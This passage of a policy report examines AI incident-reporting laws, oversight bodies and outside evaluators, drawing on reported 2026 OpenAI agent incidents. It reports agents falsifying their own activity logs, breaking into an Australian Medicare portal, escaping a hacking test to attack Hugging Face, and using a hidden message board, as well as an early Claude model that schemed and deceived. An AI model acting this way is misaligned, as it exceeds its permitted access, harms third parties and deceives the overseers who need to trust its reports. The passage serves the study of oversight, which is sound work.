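However, the state reached its view before some of the most relevant evidence was public. Snow spoke 16 days before METR published its investigation, which found that agents had falsified parts of their own activity logs. This finding makes the case for deception much stronger, although the condition about catastrophic risk could still have excluded the breach. Arnold and Llerena mainly object that the law requires a company to report an event only if it involved deception or increased risk, when officials need a report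 to find out whether it did.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that the breach would have been covered by his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The bill's definition of an incident included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, but only if this demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. OpenAI might have disputed whether the breach met that condition too.

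Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, has since asked California to strengthen it. She adds that similar breaches involving Anthropic's and Meta's models did not trigger the law either. OpenAI may have changed its mind because of the breach. A broader duty would also apply to its competitors, some of which may have undisclosed incidents.

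The EU code might have applied, because its five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches covers cyberattacks and one of the two models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale. The duty to report is less clear for the other model, a research prototype. OpenAI's staff found the stolen credentials on 20 July, so a five-day deadline counted from then would have fallen on 25 July. OpenAI had publicly announced its involvement by that date, but neither OpenAI nor the AI Office appears to have said whether the company filed a report.

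### Regulators used other laws

American officials still acted, mostly under general consumer protection law. In August, a coalition of 15 states demanded transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The states also told the company to stop the kind of testing that had led to the attack. Alabama, a member of the coalition, then issued its own subpoena, which the state's Attorney General announced in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

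Alabama's attorney general investigated whether OpenAI's failure to make its products safe had broken the state's consumer protection laws. OpenAI replied that outside advisers were helping with a thorough review and that it would give a technical report to the relevant authorities, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

California's attorney general opened an investigation in September and served a subpoena around the start of October. *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (Duball) also mentions reports that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI and other developers. California sued on 16 November, 118 days after OpenAI announced its involvement.

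Subpoenas can obtain much more information than an SB 53 report, which might have contained only a few sentences. But they depend on officials knowing that something has happened. In this case Hugging Face had noticed the attack and announced it. Prosecutors would have had no reason to ask questions about a breach that no victim noticed.

### The Medicare portal

The authorities can wait a long time to learn of a breach when the victim doesn't notice it, as happened with an Australian government website. On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public files.

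Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and texts, which the government tabled in parliament in November, to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after a retrospective review of what it called "billions" of agent runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September.

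The email went to an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff first saw it about 36 hours later, in a daily check, and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. By then, 92 days had passed since the breach. Up to 54 of those days passed before OpenAI recorded the breach, at least 29 passed between that record and the email, and 9 passed inside the Australian government.

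OpenAI had to find one event among an enormous number of runs, and presumably to check what the agent had taken. These tasks explain the first delay better than the second, since the security team had already documented the incident by 12 August. OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records, personal information or credentials, and offered a briefing. Sending the news to a general inbox made a further delay more likely.

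*Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, raised the breach in a speech at the United Nations and told Sam Altman he was disappointed by the slow disclosure. Three other government systems may also have been affected. The government set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review, and it plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

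No law on AI incidents appears to have required OpenAI to tell Australia. The country had no dedicated AI safety law, and its privacy law requires organisations to report serious breaches of personal information they hold. In this case, Services Australia held the information, and OpenAI said the agent had not reached any of it.

Even if SB 53's definition had covered the breach, the law would not have required OpenAI to tell Australia. If OpenAI discovered the breach on 12 August, SB 53's 15-day deadline would have been 27 August, two weeks before the email, and New York's 72-hour deadline would have been 15 August. But the report would have gone to a state office in the United States. SB 53 lets California pass reports to its legislature, governor and state agencies and to the federal government, and does not mention foreign governments. A duty to notify the victim directly would have been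 more useful to Australia.

### OpenAI's 19 published cases

By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). It disclosed six of them together in September (CBS News, *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*). The public therefore learned of many of the cases three to five months after they happened.

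OpenAI deserves credit for publishing these cases, because it probably could have kept them to itself. California's SB 53 requires companies to report a case in which nobody was hurt only if it meets every condition of the law's deception category, and the law does not require them to publish their incident reports.

The disadvantage of OpenAI's published cases is that the company chose which ones to publish. The California Attorney General's lawsuit alleges more than 80 losses of control, over four times the number of cases OpenAI had published by mid-October. The two counts may be based on different definitions, and one published case could include several losses of control. Without a common definition, nobody outside OpenAI can reconcile the counts.

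Public records also don't show whether any company has filed an incident report in California. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". If no company has filed a report, companies may have broken the law, or they may have had no incidents that met its definition.

A Carnegie Endowment report, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), describes the law as a first step meant to produce evidence for later policy. The law lets companies manage their own risks but gives officials the means to check their claims. The report concludes that California must still ensure officials receive enough information about serious incidents.

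### How aviation collects near misses

Since the 1970s, aviation has had a system for reporting events that almost caused harm. In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when it was safe to descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's crew.

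The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the space agency NASA took over collecting the reports. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System accepts reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others. NASA removes details that could identify whoever filed the report before it shares the lessons.

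People who report also get limited immunity. The FAA can still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspension if the pilot sent a report within ten days and the violation was inadvertent. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents or a lack of competence, and a pilot with a violation in the previous five years cannot use it. The system now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year.

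Denmark provides more direct evidence that protection encourages reporting. In 2001 it introduced a confidential system that required aviation staff to report incidents and largely protected them from punishment. Reports to its air traffic control provider rose from 15 in the previous year to 980 in the system's first year, according to the Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004). Several things changed at once, so the increase cannot be credited to protection alone, and many of the new reports may have been minor.

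### Would penalties discourage AI companies from reporting?

A penalty for causing an incident gives a company a reason to keep quiet about it, while a penalty for hiding one gives the company a reason to report it. Suppose a company discovers an incident that nobody else knows about. Reporting it would cost $30 million in lawsuits and lost business, and there is a 20% chance that the incident will become public anyway.

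With a $1 million fine for failing to report, hiding the incident has an expected cost of $6.2 million (20% of $31 million), so the company saves money by hiding it. The fine would have to exceed $120 million to make reporting cheaper. The EU's maximum fine, 3% of revenue, could be that large. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, it would be $600 million, and the expected cost of hiding the incident would be $126 million.

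Protecting companies that report could have the same effect with a much smaller fine. If confidentiality and limited immunity cut the cost of reporting from $30 million to $5 million, the company would be better off reporting even if the fine were only California's $1 million. SB 53 gives companies confidentiality but no immunity, so it doesn't prevent lawsuits over the events they report.

OpenAI's experience gives other companies some reason to be cautious about disclosing incidents. It disclosed the Hugging Face breach and later incidents, and several states then investigated it. Arnold and Llerena warn that voluntary disclosure brings a company more scrutiny than less cooperative competitors receive. But California also accuses OpenAI of disclosing too little, so fuller disclosure might have reduced its legal trouble.

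Removing names would hide the source of a report less reliably in AI than in aviation. NASA's reports come from a very large number of individuals, so removing a name usually hides who sent one. But only a few companies build the most capable AI models. For example, an anonymous report that agents had left a hacking test and attacked a website where people share AI models would have identified OpenAI to anyone who had read the news.

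AI companies also risk more by reporting than pilots do. A pilot who reports a confusing chart loses little and may prevent a crash, but a company that describes a failed safeguard may lose customers to a competitor or reveal how it trains its models. The FAA's immunity covers only inadvertent mistakes, so it would not extend to a deliberate choice such as launching a model despite a known safety finding.

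A closer equivalent would let individual testers and engineers report near misses to a neutral body. The industry has thousands of them, and most have less to lose from a report than their employers do. A description of the 6 successes could be useful to other developers even if it left out the prompts and the model's name. But as with an anonymous hotline, managers might still be able to identify the sender from the details.

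For now, the closest thing California will have to a shared record is an annual summary of incidents, due from January 2027, with companies' names removed. It will cover only critical safety incidents that the Office of Emergency Services has reviewed, so it may not include the Hugging Face breach.

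## Board committees and outside evaluators

Incident reports usually reach officials after something has gone wrong, and whistleblower laws depend on an employee who is willing to take a risk. A company could rely less on both if someone with no stake in the launch could see its testers' findings directly and act on them. Several bodies do part of this job, but most have either good access to findings or the power to stop a release, not both.

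| Body | What it sees | Whom it reports to | Can it stop a release? | Financial ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Management's safety assessments | The board of the non-profit that controls OpenAI | Yes | The non-profit owned about 26% of OpenAI in late 2025 |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Full Risk Reports and internal comments | Nobody; trustees choose their successors | Directly in one special case, otherwise through directors it elects | Trustees have no stake in Anthropic |
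| Internal audit | Company records | The board, in the usual design | No | The company pays |
| Private evaluators, such as METR | Whatever their agreement allows | The public, often after the company has reviewed the text | No | Varies; METR takes no fee but used OpenAI's models free |
| British and American government institutes | Models and some non-public safeguards | Their governments | No | Taxpayers pay |

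### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board created this committee in May 2024, with Altman as a member. He left it that September, when Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter became its chair. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured a promise that the committee could require safeguards or halt a release even if the company's own thresholds allowed it. TechCrunch reported in September 2026 that the committee has the final say on new models, including Astra. Management decides first, and the committee can overrule it.

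There appears to be no public case of the committee requesting a delay. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that it could request delays, but he declined to say whether it ever had, citing confidentiality. OpenAI has credited its framework and its researchers' tests for its decisions to slow Astra and cancel GPT-6.1 Astra. The committee may have pressed for either decision in private, or managers may have acted because they expected it to. But outsiders cannot distinguish a committee that has never needed to object from one that never would.

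The committee exists to check decisions like the one to restart hacking tests on 7 July, two days after agents had taken over an internal service. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that opposed OpenAI's restructuring plans, argues that the attorneys general secured their commitments for such choices, including how soon to resume testing after a partial repair. It sees "early warning signs" that the non-profit is not exercising enough oversight. The group has a stake in that conclusion, but OpenAI has not said whether the committee knew about the restart. TechCrunch found that Kolter had not commented publicly on the summer's incidents.

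Paul Christiano joined the committee on 9 September. While working at OpenAI, he helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training language models. He left in 2021 to found the Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a team. His technical background allows him to judge evidence that many directors would have to take on trust.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He gave subjective estimates of that risk of 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. He also asked the world to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", which suggests he does not see his place on the board as a reason for people to worry less.

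By November he had become more worried. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that he also wanted AI companies to stop some of their work on algorithms "right now". The two estimates may not measure quite the same thing. Either way, a director who publicly tells his own industry to stop some of its work is showing some independence. The committee's discussions are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether he can persuade the other members.

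OpenAI's earlier board had the formal power to dismiss Altman but could not make the dismissal last once staff and investors opposed it. The board removed him in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Helen Toner, one of the directors who had voted to remove him, later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had given it inaccurate information about safety processes. A law firm's review concluded that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety, but the directors had still struggled to get information from the managers they supervised.

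### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic announced its trust in 2023 as a group of five people who would eventually elect a majority of the company's directors. Electing directors gives the trust lasting influence over who runs the company, but it is a slow way to affect a launch. If a manager lowers a tester's rating nine days before release, the trustees may first read about it in a Risk Report months later, and replacing a director would take even longer.

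Anthropic needs the trust's approval for a Risk Report in only one situation, which involves risks that rivals already impose. There is no public example of the trust refusing that approval. Amodei presented Anthropic's pause of 30 November as the company's own step, and it is unknown what part, if any, the trustees played in it.

Under the terms announced in 2023, a large enough supermajority of Anthropic's shareholders could also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The company described this as a safeguard in case an untested arrangement went wrong. It also means that the trust would be weakest if shareholders united against it, as they might over a very expensive delay.

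### Internal audit and the framework scores

Internal auditors are employees who check whether a company follows its own rules. They are usually set up to report to a board committee, so the managers whose work they check cannot simply tell them to stop.

In 2002, Cynthia Cooper, head of internal audit at the American telecoms company WorldCom, discovered that the company had recorded everyday costs as investments, which inflated its profits. The chief financial officer asked her to postpone the audit, but she went to the head of the board's audit committee. Within weeks, WorldCom disclosed $3.8 billion in false accounting and dismissed the chief financial officer. The outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, had missed the fraud.

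An auditor at an AI company could check severity ratings in a similar way. In the earlier example, reviewers lowered 40 ratings and raised 2. Suppose they made 8 of the 40 reductions without new evidence. An auditor who checked 10 of the 40 at random would have about a 92% chance of finding at least one of the 8. The auditor would only have to check whether the file contained a reason for the change, without deciding whether the model was safe.

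In their December 2025 assessment of twelve safety frameworks, Stelling and colleagues found that most companies make no written commitment to this kind of check. They judged each company on every criterion and published the reasoning and quotations behind all 780 judgements. Overall scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere.

The median score on governance was 20%. This part of the assessment covers decision-making, audit, board oversight, risk culture, transparency and people whose job is to challenge decisions.

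| Area | Median company | A company that adopted every best practice found among the twelve |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest in governance. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can copy governance practices from older industries, but that some methods for analysing AI risk do not exist yet. Immature science is therefore a weaker excuse for poor oversight than for poor risk analysis.

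The scores are a poor guide to risk culture because they measure only written commitments, and a company can write that it welcomes dissent even if its testers stay silent. They also predate Anthropic's 2026 revisions, which sent staff comments to the board and the trust.

### Altman's promise of access

Outside evaluators have no vote on a release, so their influence depends on what they can see. Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators access like an employee's. Altman then promised on 12 September 2026 that OpenAI would also give them "ongoing, employee-like access", as quoted by Korbak and colleagues.

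Within a week, researchers published a letter setting conditions for such arrangements, backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). OpenAI then issued its own terms. Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) describes four areas for testing and seven principles. One principle gives a company time to fix a problem before the evaluator publishes it.

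On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes many of the terms:

- Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, to study whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether safeguards would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and can set its own priorities within that run.
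- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems in training.
- Transluce will also take part in the programme, which covers alignment, safeguards and monitoring.

Depending on the assessment, the evaluators can use unreleased versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring records. This is much more than outside evaluators usually get before a launch. The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October feared the company might use their firing to end its work with METR, and this access partly answers that fear.

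Still, the evaluators have less access than employees do. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to OpenAI's staff and none could read its internal Slack messages. Apollo may speak freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance.

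OpenAI replied that nobody had yet set standards for this kind of work and that it expected to deepen the relationships. It added that assessors could ask to speak to people not on the approved list. Mowshowitz thinks the programme is welcome but falls short of what Altman promised. He points out that OpenAI presented the programme as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention the September pledge.

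The restrictions matter because in July METR learned a lot about how OpenAI's agents had behaved but very little about which staff had noticed. Apollo's and METR's new assessments also concentrate on models and monitors, and neither covers how managers rate a finding or decide on a release. An assessor could read every transcript from a training run without learning that two employees had emailed executives about it. Assessors tend to get that sort of information from a conversation or an internal message.

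### What evaluators can publish, and when

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, even evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removals affect its conclusions.

The rule about conversations is stricter. Suppose an approved engineer tells Apollo that colleagues saw agents using a hidden message board and let the test continue. Apollo cannot publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, for example from the test's records. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and mistakes, but it also lets the company keep a true and embarrassing account out of the report, though readers would at least know that something was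 missing.

Reviews by board committees and outside evaluators can affect a launch only if they come early enough. The best public example of an outside evaluator influencing a launch comes from May 2025, when Apollo tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised Anthropic not to release it because of how readily it schemed and deceived. Anthropic published the advice in its safety report and released a later version that it had trained further. Apollo could not have blocked the launch, but its advice was useful because it arrived while Anthropic could still change the model.

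Apollo had only three days with GPT-6 Astra in 2026, which left no time for that. Four months is a great improvement, but GPT-6.2 Astra came out less than three months after GPT-6 Astra. At that pace, by the time a careful assessment is finished, customers may already be using the model, or OpenAI may have replaced it. The assessment could still improve the next model's training and monitoring.

Government institutes don't need the companies' money, but they also depend on the companies' cooperation. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluation can help even if it finds nothing, since research on auditing suggests that employees do better work when they expect an audit. For example, a manager who knows that METR may read the file next month has a reason to write down why a rating changed.

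### Who pays the auditor

Financial auditors have faced this conflict for decades, because the companies they audit usually pay them. Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron in 2000 and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding large debts. In 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which made a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring and paying a public company's auditor. The act also banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit and created a regulator to inspect their work.

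Enron is one case, and broader studies are less clear. *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) found no significant link between how much auditors earned from other services and their willingness to warn that a struggling client might fail. The risk of lawsuits and damaged reputations may offset auditors' temptation to please a client.

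Bond ratings provide a cleaner comparison. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies whose bonds it rated, while Standard & Poor's continued to charge investors until 1974. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), Jiang, Stanford and Xie found that Moody's gave the same bonds higher ratings than Standard & Poor's did in those years. After Standard & Poor's also started charging companies, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

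The best experiment comes from pollution control. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire auditors to measure their emissions, and the auditors often reported readings just under the legal limit. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues randomly chose some factories for a new system (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). A central fund paid their auditors a fixed fee, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, and other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution. The researchers made these changes together, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of payment.

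AI companies choose their own evaluators, as companies did under the old system in Gujarat. Suppose an evaluator earns $2 million a year from one developer, and a harsh report would cut the chance of renewal from 90% to 50%. An honest but harsh report would then cost the evaluator $800,000 in expected revenue over the next year alone. METR avoids this problem by refusing payment, but it still needs the company's permission to do another evaluation, and it has acknowledged that this affected some of its drafting.

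Some outside evaluators also have closer ties to AI companies. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He takes the refusal as a good sign about Goodfire's motives, though he also thinks its role looks much like contract work. People also move between evaluators and AI companies. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo before he joined OpenAI, and Wang had led a team at the British institute. This movement is probably unavoidable in a small field, and it helps evaluators understand what they are evaluating. OpenAI's rules for the new programme include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods.

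### California's auditing laws

California has begun to regulate third-party AI auditors. On 9 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed Senate Bill 813 and Assembly Bill 1405. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) describes the bills as a framework for independent verification and a state registry.

California's SB 813 lets the state's Government Operations Agency designate "independent verification organizations" to assess AI models and systems. By 1 January 2028, the agency must have criteria for choosing them. An Assembly analysis of an earlier version of the bill described them as "super-auditors", able to judge whether a system does better than the legal minimum.

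AB 1405 covers auditors more generally. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the agency must set up the registry by 1 January 2029, after which only auditors on it may carry out a "covered AI audit". Such an audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. According to CIO Dive, the registry will have standards for independence, transparency and integrity.

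The laws specify who may audit, but they appear to let each company choose whether to hire an auditor and which one. For example, they would not have required OpenAI to let anyone examine the July restart. The definition of a covered audit could still be useful, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks. An audit of whether a company had followed its framework could therefore include how a finding reached the people who approved a release.

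OpenAI supported both bills and called for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do. The Business Software Alliance, which represents software companies, opposed the bills because national and international standards are still developing and California's rules might conflict with them. Its worry about a patchwork of rules has some basis. Newsom's office called the laws the first of their kind in the country, but Virginia had enacted a licensing system for independent verification organisations in April, according to LegiList (2026).

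A slow start gives California time to work out what a competent AI auditor should know, which nobody has settled. It also leaves almost 28 months between the signing and the registry deadline. In the first three of those months, OpenAI cancelled one version of Astra and released another.
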